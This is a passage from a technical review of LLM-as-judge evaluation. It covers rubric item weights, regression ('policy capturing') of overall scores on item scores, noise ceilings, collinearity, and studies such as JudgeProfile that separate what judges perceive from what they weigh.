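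| Judge | Verdicts that differed between formats | Verdicts that changed when the whole-rubric call was repeated | Cost of separate calls relative to whole-rubric calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 1.82 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 1.79 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 1.23 |

Ordinary variation between runs explains about half of the differences. A model update could explain some of the rest, because the researchers ran the two formats eight days apart. Still, two formats with equal overall accuracy can credit different items in the same answer, so an item's error rates should be measured in the format that produced the published scores.

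Other studies support checking each item in a separate call. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of how well judges check whether answers follow instructions, found that judges were more accurate this way than when they were given the whole checklist at once. Peng and colleagues found that grouping items saved money but reduced accuracy somewhat.

### What to publish beside a score

A reader can recalculate an item's contribution and assess how far to trust it if the score comes with the following information:

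| Information | What to include |
|---|---|
| Rubric version | The full text of every item, with a version number or date |
| Weights | The weights applied to each answer, if they differ from those printed in the rubric |
| Formula | The calculation, including penalties, limits, rounding and the treatment of missing verdicts |
| Judge version | The exact model version, prompt, settings, call format and date |
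| Item verdicts | Every verdict on every answer, including "cannot assess" and unreadable replies |
| Error rates per item | False accepts and false rejects, the number of labelled answers behind each rate, and intervals that account for shared questions |

Missing verdicts can change a score considerably. Suppose the judge can't assess the dose in the fever reply. *Autorubric* can skip the item, which gives 9/11 (0.82), or count it as zero, which gives 9/15 (0.60). *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the handling of unreadable replies as part of what makes a judge auditable.

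Zhu reports that, with a pass mark of five, 92.8% of decisions were correct on the 180 readable replies. Counting the 30 unreadable replies as errors lowers the figure to 79.5% of all 210. Zhu also recommends reporting any reliability coefficient alongside a description of how much the graded answers varied and the value that error-free verdicts would produce.

Providers can update a model without renaming it, and the new version can shift the scores, so developers should keep the labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that they can measure a new judge's error rates by running it on the existing labelled set, with no new human labels.

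## Estimating item weights from many overall scores

Labelled answers show which of a judge's verdicts are right, but not how much each verdict counts when the judge picks the overall score itself. Suppose a judge decides the five items for the fever reply and then rates the reply 5 out of 10. The record doesn't show how many points the reply lost for the missing dose. If many answers are graded on the same rubric, an analyst can use regression to estimate that loss as the fitted weight of the dose item.

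### Policy capturing

Psychologists have long used this approach, which they call "policy capturing", to study human experts. A researcher shows an expert many cases described by the same set of facts, or "cues", collects an overall judgement on each, and finds the weights on the cues that best reproduce the judgements. By the early 1970s this work had grown enough that a review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein took up most of a journal issue, with an introduction by Edwards (1971), *Bayesian and Regression Models of Human Information Processing*.

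A weighted sum doesn't always describe how people judge. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors from Standard & Poor's reports. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors, so the effect of one factor depended on the others. An LLM judge would do the same if it gave credit for plain language only when a reply also listed the warning signs.

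Birnbaum (1976) found that when people made intuitive predictions, each cue had less effect the more cues they had, which suggests that they were averaging the cues rather than summing them. If an LLM judge also averages, the dose will count for more when only two items apply to a reply than when all five do.

An analyst could also ask the judge for its weights. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* tested this approach with people, comparing regression with models built from the weights participants stated. Regression reproduced their judgements most accurately, but the two kinds of model made very similar predictions for participants whose stated policies were essentially linear.

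Very different weights can produce similar predictions. If two items correlate at 0.93, a total with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 correlates at 0.97 with a total that has the weights swapped. A judge's stated weights could therefore rank the items in the wrong order and still predict its overall scores well.

### The regression step by step

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose one rubric and a few hundred answers of varied quality, including answers that are good on some items and poor on others.
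2. Collect a score on every item and an overall score for each answer.
3. Set aside about a fifth of the questions, with all their answers, for testing.
4. Fit a linear model to the remaining answers.
5. Fit a second model that also allows for curves and combinations of items.
6. Use both models to predict the overall scores of the answers set aside.
7. Resample whole questions, refit the chosen model about 1,000 times, and report the middle 95% of the estimates for each weight.

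The linear model is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall score of answer $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its score on item $j$, $\beta_j$ is the fitted weight and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part that the items don't predict. The second model adds the square of each item score and the product of each pair:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{jj} f_{ij}^2 + \sum_{j<l} \beta_{jl} f_{ij} f_{il}$$

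With five items, this raises the number of terms from 5 to 20. If the items are yes/no, the total is 15, because 0 and 1 equal their own squares and squared terms would be redundant.

The usual measure of fit is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted score and $\bar{o}$ the average. It is the share of the variance in overall scores that the model explains. On the answers used for fitting, $R^2$ can only rise as the analyst adds terms. With 100 answers, 20 terms that had nothing to do with the overall score would still explain about 20% of its variance by chance. On answers set aside for testing, useless terms usually lower $R^2$, which can even fall below zero.

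A high $R^2$ from the linear model doesn't rule out an important combination of items. Take an invented judge that gives these average ratings out of 100, with equal numbers of replies in each cell:

| | Difficult language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| No warning signs | 20 | 22 |
| Warning signs | 60 | 90 |

Plain language adds 2 points to a reply without the warning signs and 30 points to a reply with them. The linear model gives plain language a weight of 16, which is wrong for every reply, even though the model's $R^2$ for these averages is 0.94. A writer who relied on that weight would waste effort simplifying the language of a reply that lacked the warning signs.

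When the item scores come from separate calls or from people, random errors in them tend to make the fitted weights too small.

### Judges whose overall scores did not follow their item scores

Feuer and colleagues applied both models to four LLM judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The judges scored each tested model's answer against a baseline model's on the study's five items, from correctness to style, and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues call the larger of the two $R^2$ values schematic adherence.

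| Judge | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

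When DeepSeek didn't reason first, all five of its item scores together barely helped predict its overall verdict. But the teaching assistants' scores on most RiceChem questions followed the item verdicts almost exactly.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, and recent studies use models several generations newer. The percentages show how far a judge can depart from its own item scores, but they can't be used to predict how far a current judge will. Results also differ greatly across judges and tasks. Bhat and Varma's study, for example, found a much closer fit.

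The study found little separation between the items either. Most pairs had rank correlations above 0.93, averaged across the four judges. Conciseness was the exception, and it scored well on a second measure, "psychometric validity", which rewards items whose scores are consistent and distinct from those of other items. Feuer and colleagues attribute this partly to the judges ignoring conciseness in their overall verdicts.

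Scoring the five items together does not seem to have caused these results. When the judges scored each item separately, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same.

### Why converted rankings look almost perfect

Arena-Hard Auto turns each verdict into a win or a loss against the baseline, counts strong preferences three times, and estimates one strength for each tested model, similar to a chess player's Elo rating. It publishes these estimates instead of average verdicts. After the conversion, the linear model's $R^2$ was 0.998 and the larger model's was 1.000. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the conversion hides the uncertainty in the original verdicts.

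Averaging alone could produce much of this improvement. Suppose the items explain only 10% of the variance in overall scores, all of it through differences between the tested models, and the other 90% is noise that varies from answer to answer. Averaging 500 answers per model divides the noise variance by 500:

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90/500} = 0.98$$

The items would then explain 98% of the variance between model averages. This makes averages suitable for ranking models even with a noisy judge, provided the noise doesn't systematically favour one model. Averages don't explain why a particular answer received its score.

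The $R^2$ of 1.000 may also be the result of overfitting. One of the study's sets has only 11 models besides the baseline. If each model supplies one row of data, a regression with 21 coefficients (20 terms and a constant) can fit any 11 scores exactly. Even the linear model would reach an $R^2$ of about 0.5 by chance with five irrelevant items. An analyst should fit weights to individual answers, before any such conversion.

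### Is the unexplained part hidden bias?

If a judge's item scores don't explain its overall score, one possibility is that the judge is rewarding something outside the rubric. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, adopt this reading. Their method limits how much a measured bias can affect published scores, in three steps:

1. Estimate how sensitive the judge is to the bias, for example by reformatting answers and measuring the typical change in score.
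2. Pull all the scores towards a central value, which shrinks the effect of the bias.
3. Add random noise, calibrated so that the bias has at most a small, chosen probability of moving the scores by more than a set tolerance.

With a tolerance of 0.5 and a probability of 1%, the adjusted scores of four judges still had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings.

For "schematic" bias, however, the researchers don't alter any answers. They calculate the sensitivity from schematic adherence:

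$$S = \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

They describe $S$ as "the fraction of judgment variance attributable to factors outside the explicit rubric". That fraction is at most $1 - R^2$, but $S$ is the square root of $1 - R^2$. For GPT-4o-mini, 26% of the variance is unexplained, but $S$ is 0.51. $S$ is a ratio of standard deviations, so converting it to points on the judge's scale requires multiplying it by the standard deviation of the overall scores.

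The larger problem is that several things besides bias lower $R^2$.

**Random variation.** A judge may give different overall verdicts even when its item scores are the same. Each judge was run five times to measure this variation, but the formula for $S$ can't separate it from bias.

**Unparsed verdicts.** The 2025 study recorded "no preference" when a program couldn't extract a verdict from a judge's reply. If only the overall verdict is missing, this weakens the relationship between the overall verdict and the items. For example, if the items predict the overall verdict perfectly and a random 15% of overall verdicts are recorded as ties, $R^2$ falls to 0.85 when the average verdict is a tie, and lower when it isn't.

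Recording unreadable verdicts as ties probably explains little of DeepSeek's result. With reasoning off, 13% to 17% of its item verdicts were unreadable, but the rate was almost the same for every item, which suggests that whole replies had failed. A reply recorded as a tie on every item and overall is consistent with a weighted sum, so it would hardly lower $R^2$ and could raise it. QwQ's failure rate fell from 5.2% on one set of models to 0.8% on another, while its unexplained variance stayed at about 60%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's failure rate varied by item, with 33.1% of its safety verdicts unreadable but only 0.1% of its correctness verdicts. Recording so many safety verdicts as ties makes its weight on safety hard to interpret.

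**A wrong formula.** Adding squares and products raised $R^2$ by at most 0.037, so combinations of items explain little of the gap. But the prompt told judges to consider how much each item should count for the particular task. A judge that did this would weight items differently on different questions, which neither model allows for.

A judge with no noise or bias might weigh correctness at 0.8 and style at 0.2 on half of the questions, and do the reverse on the other half. If the two items are uncorrelated and vary equally, a single set of weights explains only 74% of the variance in its overall scores. If they correlate at 0.93, it explains 99%, because the two scores are so similar that it hardly matters which one the judge weighs more. Varying weights are therefore a better explanation for rubrics with distinct items than for these judges, unless the judges' item scores were much less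 alike on individual answers than the rank correlations suggest.

A judge might lower its rating because of a quality missing from the rubric. For example, it might penalize a reply about fever for recommending aspirin, which none of the five items mentions. This also produces unexplained variance, but the sensible response is to add an item.

A bias can also leave $R^2$ unchanged. A judge that favours long answers might raise all their item scores and raise the overall score to match. The items would then predict the overall score perfectly, and $S$ would be zero despite the bias. So $S$ is neither an upper nor a lower limit on bias, although an overestimate would only make the adjusted scores more conservative than necessary.

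### How much noise limits the fit

Random variation in scores can be large. In *The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each scored the same answers to 29 questions 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Variation within questions made up 44.7% of the total variance.

Suppose that an analyst wants to predict such scores from item scores collected in separate calls. The items can't predict variation that differs at random from run to run, so there is a limit to $R^2$, called the noise ceiling:

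$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

When 44.7% of the variance in the overall scores is noise, the ceiling on $R^2$ is 0.553, even for a judge that follows the rubric exactly. Noise in the item scores would lower $R^2$ further. If the best weighted sum of the items were equally noisy, $R^2$ would be about 0.31 (0.553²).

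The pooled noise estimate of 44.7% is probably too high for a single judge. Yagubyan also calculated how much of each judge's score variance came from real differences between answers, and got 58% for GPT-4o-mini and 77% for GPT-4.1-mini, which implies noise of 42% and 23%. The pooled figure is higher than both, so it may include differences between the two judges or between the two answers to each question.

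The noise share also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Those in the study averaged 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would make up 8% of the variance, and the ceiling would be 0.92. An analyst should therefore measure the ceiling on the answers used in the regression.

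#### When item and overall scores share one reply

The ceiling no longer applies in this form if the judge gives its item scores and overall score in the same reply, as in the 2025 study. The judge writes its item scores before its overall score, so random variation in the item scores can carry over to the overall score. Suppose a judge gives points for the dose in the fever reply's footnote on some runs but misses it on others. If it adds up the points, its overall score varies between 13/15 and 9/15, but the item scores predict it perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1 even though the overall score is unreliable.

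In this case, only variation that enters after the judge has scored the items lowers $R^2$, so subtracting Yagubyan's 44.7% from QwQ's 60% would not isolate bias. An analyst can measure the relevant noise by holding fixed the item scores in a judge's reply and having the judge generate the overall score several times.

A second method also works with judges that don't allow this:

1. Have the judge grade every answer twice, giving item scores and an overall score each time.
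2. Fit one set of weights to both runs.
3. For each answer and run, subtract the predicted overall score from the actual one.
4. Correlate the remainders from the first run with those from the second.

If the items leave 40% of the variance unexplained and the remainders correlate at 0.7 between two scorings of the same answers, about 28 percentage points are stable and 12 are noise. The stable part could come from a wrong formula for combining the items, a quality missing from the rubric, or a bias in the judge. The analyst can distinguish these by fitting separate weights for each type of question and then adding features such as answer length to the model. If length explains most of the remaining variance, the judge may be favouring long answers, though long answers may also be better in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

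As in the test for subscores, the two runs should differ in a detail that shouldn't matter. In Yagubyan's pairwise comparisons, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that differed from the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But at the usual temperature, switching to an equivalent prompt with different wording changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Repeating a single prompt would not have revealed these changes.

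### Items that rise and fall together

High correlations between items, whether they come from halo or from the answers themselves, make it hard to tell which item the judge is using. An older finding illustrates the difficulty. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the overall benchmark scores of language models with their scores on the same five items. Averaged over four judges, the correlations were:

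| Item | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers concluded that the judges gave style the most weight. The judges were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. It also concerns whole models instead of individual answers. A model with better style may also have been more complete, and an item's correlation with the overall score includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany that item.

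The same study then edited one model's answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Adding one important factual error to each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, although the compression instructions prohibited removing factual claims. Shortening the answers therefore had a large effect on the overall score, even though conciseness had almost no correlation with it.

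Regression is better than separate correlations because it compares answers that differ on one item and match on the others. When two items nearly always move together, however, few answers provide that comparison. The variance inflation factor measures the cost:

$$\text{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

$R_j^2$ is the share of the variance in item $j$ that the other items explain. For two items that correlate at 0.93, it is 0.93² = 0.865, so the factor is about 7.4. The standard error of each weight is multiplied by the square root of the factor, which makes it about 2.7 times as large as with uncorrelated items. With five items that all correlate at 0.93, the factor is 11.5 and the standard errors are 3.4 times as large. The study's 0.93 is a rank correlation, so these factors are illustrations, and an analyst should calculate them from the actual item scores.

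For example, suppose that a judge's true weights are 0.5 for correctness and 0.3 for style. An analyst has 400 answers, and the item scores and the unexplained part each have a standard deviation of 1. The typical 95% intervals would be:

| | True weight | Uncorrelated items | Correlation of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.23 to 0.77 |
| Style | 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.03 to 0.57 |
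| Both together | 0.8 | 0.66 to 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.90 |

When correctness and style are correlated, the analyst can't tell which counts for more, and would need about 3,000 answers to get intervals as narrow as those for uncorrelated items. But the estimate of their combined weight is more precise than it would be if they were uncorrelated. An analyst who can't separate two items should therefore report one weight for the pair. Dropping one item would be misleading, because the other's estimated weight would then include most of the dropped item's weight.

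Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It doesn't lower $R^2$ or bias the weights. The model can predict new overall scores very well even when its individual weights are almost meaningless, so the intervals are still needed when the fit on held-out answers is good.

Correlation between items also affects which numbers to report. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* notes that different measures of importance often disagree when cues are correlated. It recommends the raw regression weight, the expected change in the overall rating when one cue changes by one unit, because that weight doesn't depend on how the cues correlate. In the example above, the judge's weight on style is 0.3 throughout, but the correlation between style and the overall score is 0.26 when the items are uncorrelated and 0.60 when they correlate at 0.93. The raw weight still includes the effect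 of any quality that the model leaves out, as with the source that seemed to be worth 40 points.

The best remedy is to include answers that score high on one item and low on another, such as well-written replies with a factual error and correct replies in clumsy prose. An analyst can look for them among existing answers or write some, as long as the written ones resemble what the judge normally grades. Lowering the correlation from 0.93 to 0.5 would reduce the variance inflation factor to 1.3, and 400 answers would then be enough to estimate each weight to within about 0.11 instead of 0.27.

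## Whether judges differ in what they see or in what they weigh

Fitted weights can also help explain why judges disagree. Suppose two judges compare two replies to a question about treating a fever. Reply A is short and gives the correct dose, while reply B is more detailed but gets the dose wrong. The first judge prefers A and the second prefers B. The second judge may have missed the error, or it may have detected it but given more weight to detail. A developer would fix the first problem by using a judge that checks doses better, and the second by deciding how much the dose should count.

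*JudgeProfile* appears to be the largest attempt to separate these two causes, which it calls perception and prioritisation. Researchers at Meta and three universities took 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 language models compare them on 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour. In each call, a judge chose which answer had more of one attribute, regardless of which was better. Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers repeated every comparison with the answers swapped, for a total of about 182.7 million calls (50,013 × 21 × 87 × 2). Each judge also chose an overall winner in a separate call.

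For judge $j$ and attribute $k$, the judgement $d_{jk}$ is +1 if both calls point to answer A, −1 if both point to B, and 0 otherwise. A logistic model then predicts the judge's overall choice:

$$\Pr(\text{judge } j \text{ chooses A}) = \sigma\Big(b_j + \sum_{k=1}^{87} w_{jk}\, d_{jk}\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Motwani and colleagues' calculation, $b_j$ is a constant and $w_{jk}$ is the fitted weight. Each product $w_{jk}d_{jk}$ is one attribute's contribution to the predicted log-odds of choosing A.

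Suppose both judges of the fever replies find A more correct (+1) and B more detailed (−1), and both have a constant of zero. If the first judge's weights are 1.2 for correctness and 0.6 for detail, the sum is +0.6 and the model gives A a 65% chance of winning. If the second judge's weights are 0.4 and 0.9, the sum is −0.5 and the chance is 38%. The model predicts different winners only because the judges weigh correctness and detail differently.

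### How far judges agree on attributes

The main analysis leaves out the two smallest models, which chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. Pairs of the other 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners, a pattern the researchers call "hidden consensus". In one case, 8 judges preferred one answer about home workouts and 11 preferred the other. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view found the first more insightful.

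Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that the models had disagreed on. They agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons, but the researchers had picked these pairs by hand.

Agreement was much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. These figures cover all 21 judges:

| Attribute | Agreement, same winner | Agreement, different winners |
|---|---|---|
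| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| Strategy quality | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Final-answer correctness | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges who pick different winners can easily agree on which answer is longer, but they often disagree on which is correct. Their agreement averaged 76.8% on the quarter of attributes with the largest fitted weights and 87.1% on the quarter with the smallest.

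The large drop for correctness has two possible explanations. Judges may choose different winners because they disagree about the facts, or a judge that favors an answer overall may also be more likely to call it correct. Separate calls don't rule out this halo effect.

### What happens without the consistency filter

The 85.9% figure covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. When the judges chose different winners, only 22% of attribute comparisons met this condition. An appendix repeats the analysis using only each judge's first call, and agreement falls to 69.5%.

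The filter also made attributes look easier to agree on than overall winners. The appendix compares the two on the same answer pairs:

| Attribute judgements used | Agreement on the winner | Agreement on all 87 attributes | Agreement on the 20 most reliable attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both orders | 77.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| First call only | 76.7% | 76.5% | 81.0% |

With one call per attribute, the advantage disappears for the full list and shrinks to about four points for the reliable attributes. The original comparison was uneven because judges gave their overall verdict in only one order, so there was no equivalent way to remove unstable verdicts.

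In another check, which counts "no clear difference" as a possible answer, agreement on attributes falls below agreement on winners (a kappa of 0.425 versus 0.491). Two judges usually agree on the direction of a difference when both see a stable one, but they often disagree about whether there is one, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than the headline figure suggests.

### Evidence that priorities differ

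To look for differences in how judges weigh attributes, the researchers selected cases in which two judges gave stable judgements on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute.

The 14.5% depends on the minimum number of shared attributes. It rises to 20.8% with a minimum of five and falls to 7.5% with a minimum of 40. Raising the minimum also changes which answer pairs qualify, so this trend doesn't show that complete agreement on attributes would eliminate disagreement about winners. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from qualities without a stable judgement that the judges perceived differently, or from random variation, since each judge gave its verdict only once.

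The fitted weights are stronger evidence that judges differ in what they weigh. The researchers divided the answer pairs in half and estimated each judge's weights twice. After a correction for the smaller samples, each judge's two sets of weights correlated at 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. Estimation error explains little of that gap, because the average correlation was 0.944 in a simulation where all 19 judges had identical true weights.

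Differences in perception don't explain why the judges' weights differ either. When the researchers gave every judge the same majority attribute judgements, the weights still differed, with an average correlation of 0.575. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma 3 27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. The shared judgements predicted each judge's choices almost as well as its own did, with 82.0% accuracy compared with 82.2%.

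Another test suggests that perception matters more than the phrase "hidden consensus" implies. The researchers replaced one part of a judge's model at a time. Using another judge's weights reduced prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 79.9%, while using another judge's attribute judgements reduced it to 73.9%. The two replacements differ in size, so the results can't divide disagreement into exact shares.

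### Reweighting a judge

If a judge assesses the attributes of answers accurately but weighs them badly, a developer can keep its attribute judgements and combine them differently. For each dataset, the researchers fitted new weights to the preferred answers in 75% of the labelled pairs and tested them on the rest. Average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and each of the 21 judges improved on average.

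The RM-Bench dataset inflates the average gain. The researchers used only RM-Bench pairs in which the preferred answer was plain and the rejected one was elaborate, so the new weights could end up favouring plain answers. Agreement on RM-Bench rose by 29.37 points, and without it the average gain is 3.99 points.

Some of the remaining gain may come from replacing unusable verdicts. The researchers counted an unreadable overall verdict as an error, whereas a weighted sum almost always produces a winner. On one set of summaries, Qwen3.5-4B originally matched only 33.7% of the labels, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so its improvement to 61.1% may be partly due to having more usable verdicts.

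Reweighting can also discard information. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, average agreement fell by 2.35 points. Agreement for Kimi K3, the largest judge, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Its overall verdicts probably reflected something about correctness that the attribute comparisons missed.

With 256 labels per dataset, the method beat fine-tuning on the same labels for all four judges tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four. The full method uses 87 attributes and takes 174 calls per pair of answers. Using six well-chosen attributes takes 12 calls and achieved 70% to 87% of the full method's gain.

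The new weights are also specific to the labels. Choosing the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in the Nectar dataset but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, so reusing weights from Nectar on PPE Best-of-K could make the judge worse.

### Writing weights into a prompt

The obvious alternative to reweighting is to tell the judge which attributes matter. For each judge and dataset, the researchers wrote a rubric that named the six attributes with the largest weights in the model fitted to the labels. They compared this rubric with a weighted sum of the same six attributes. "Alignment" measures how closely the weights inferred from the judge's verdicts match the target weights, where 100 is a perfect match.

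| Judge | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric | Accuracy, weighted sum | Alignment, no rubric | Alignment, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.79% | 66.83% | 68.58% | 58.89 | 54.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.74% | 68.14% | 70.94% | 60.46 | 74.26 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.79% | 73.33% | 73.26% | 51.21 | 71.53 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.91% | 68.07% | 70.69% | 69.89 | 71.87 |

The rubric made every judge more accurate. It moved the weights closer to the target for three judges, though only slightly for Llama 4 Scout, and further from it for Qwen3.5-4B. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a judge's weights are closer to the target.

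The original attribute judgements also predicted all four judges' verdicts less well when the judges had the rubric, by 2.6 to 3.5 points. The rubric may have changed what the judges noticed or led them to combine attributes in a way that a weighted sum doesn't capture. To find out which, the researchers would have had to ask the attribute questions again with the rubric in the prompt.

These rubrics named attributes without giving numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge would respond to "correctness: 60%". *One for All* (2025) comes closer because some of its prompts for evaluating suppliers stated the weights. Adding worked examples improved accuracy more with those prompts than with prompts that left the weights out. But a model can become more accurate without giving a criterion exactly 60% of the weight.

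An analyst can check how a judge weighs items by fitting weights to its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to use known weights in decisions such as which of two flats to buy, then estimated the weights from 5,000 choices and compared them with the intended ones. Asking the model is less reliable. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models' reports only partly matched the attribute that best predicted their choices.

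Anyone who needs exact weights should have the judge return a verdict on each item, then apply the weights in a formula outside the prompt. *Not All Criteria Matter* does this, setting the weights from the user's request and the rubric alone and using the same weights for every answer to that request. Weights inside a prompt can still guide the judge, but a reader shouldn't use them to calculate how many points an item contributed.

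### How to read the 87 weights

The fitted weights describe a judge's behaviour, and the researchers say they do not describe its internal computation. A judge could make the same choices without forming 87 separate judgements or adding them up.

Many of the attributes overlap, such as depth, explanatory depth, detail level, informativeness and insightfulness, so collinearity affects their weights. Depth has the smallest average weight of all 87 attributes, about a quarter of the typical size, while insightfulness has an above-average weight. The regression may have assigned depth's effect to its near-synonyms, so the small weight doesn't show that judges ignore depth.

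High reproducibility doesn't solve this problem, because both halves of the data contain the same overlaps. The appendices acknowledge that correlated attributes affect the weights but report no test of whether merging related attributes changes the results.

A linear model can also miss thresholds. A judge might tolerate small errors in a dose but reject any answer with a dangerous error. The data record only which answer is more accurate, so a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose can both count as −1, and even a more flexible model couldn't recover the threshold. The researchers asked judges how large each difference was but left those sizes out of the analysis.

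They also didn't test models with combinations of attributes or with weights that depend on the question. Such effects could help explain why fine-tuning did better with all the training labels, but the comparison doesn't identify the cause.

### Discovering attributes from the data

A fixed list cannot reveal a quality that its authors left out. In *JudgeProfile*, people chose the attributes before looking at the judges' preferences. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, derive them from pairs of answers instead:

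1. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns 32 features that describe these differences, with about four active for any pair.
3. A language model looks at five pairs with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers. Another model tests the description on 300 other pairs.
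4. A logistic regression estimates how strongly each feature predicts the preferred answer, after allowing for length.

Across seven preference datasets, the features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. On votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points, and formatting such as headings and lists raised it by 19. Movva and colleagues caution that these correlations may not be causal. They also learned separate weights for individual annotators from a few examples each, which improved predictions of those annotators' choices.

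Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, applied this method and four others to the verdicts of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs. All three judges favoured answers about concrete, measurable processes over answers that embraced flexibility and uncertainty, while people tended to have the opposite preference.

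Wedgwood and colleagues also found a trade-off between explaining verdicts and predicting them. The sparse autoencoder produced 18 features with reliable descriptions but scored only 0.61 to 0.66 on prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a neural network trained on the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 had reliable descriptions. The researchers attribute the gap to non-linear relationships. The network also received the question as input, so it may have learned priorities that vary by question.

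Both teams removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. This is a serious gap for auditing a judge, because final-answer correctness had the second-largest average weight in *JudgeProfile*, after harmfulness. A sensible approach is to start with the rubric's items, then search for features that predict what those items don't explain.

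Discovered attributes can also improve a rubric. *PReMISE* (2026) uses preference data to find criteria and then audits the resulting rubrics. Selecting criteria by how they ranked on preference data raised judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The audit found that high agreement between judges did not mean a rubric was hard to exploit.

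## Testing an item's influence by changing the answer or the rubric

Fitted weights show which qualities accompany a judge's preferences. *JudgeProfile* reports similar importance for humour and verbosity (0.819 and 0.795 on the same scale), but adding jokes wouldn't necessarily win more comparisons, because funny answers may also be livelier or suit the request better. Testing whether a quality itself moves the score requires changing it and having the judge grade again.

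### What a good fit can hide

A judge's item scores can predict its overall score almost perfectly even if it never combines them. Suppose a judge forms one general impression of an answer and reports it as the overall score. It then produces five item scores by adding random noise to the impression, with half as much variance as the impression itself. A regression on the five item scores would explain

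$$R^2 = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5/5} = 0.91$$

of the variance in the overall scores, and all five items would get the same positive weight. But none of the item scores had any effect on the overall score.

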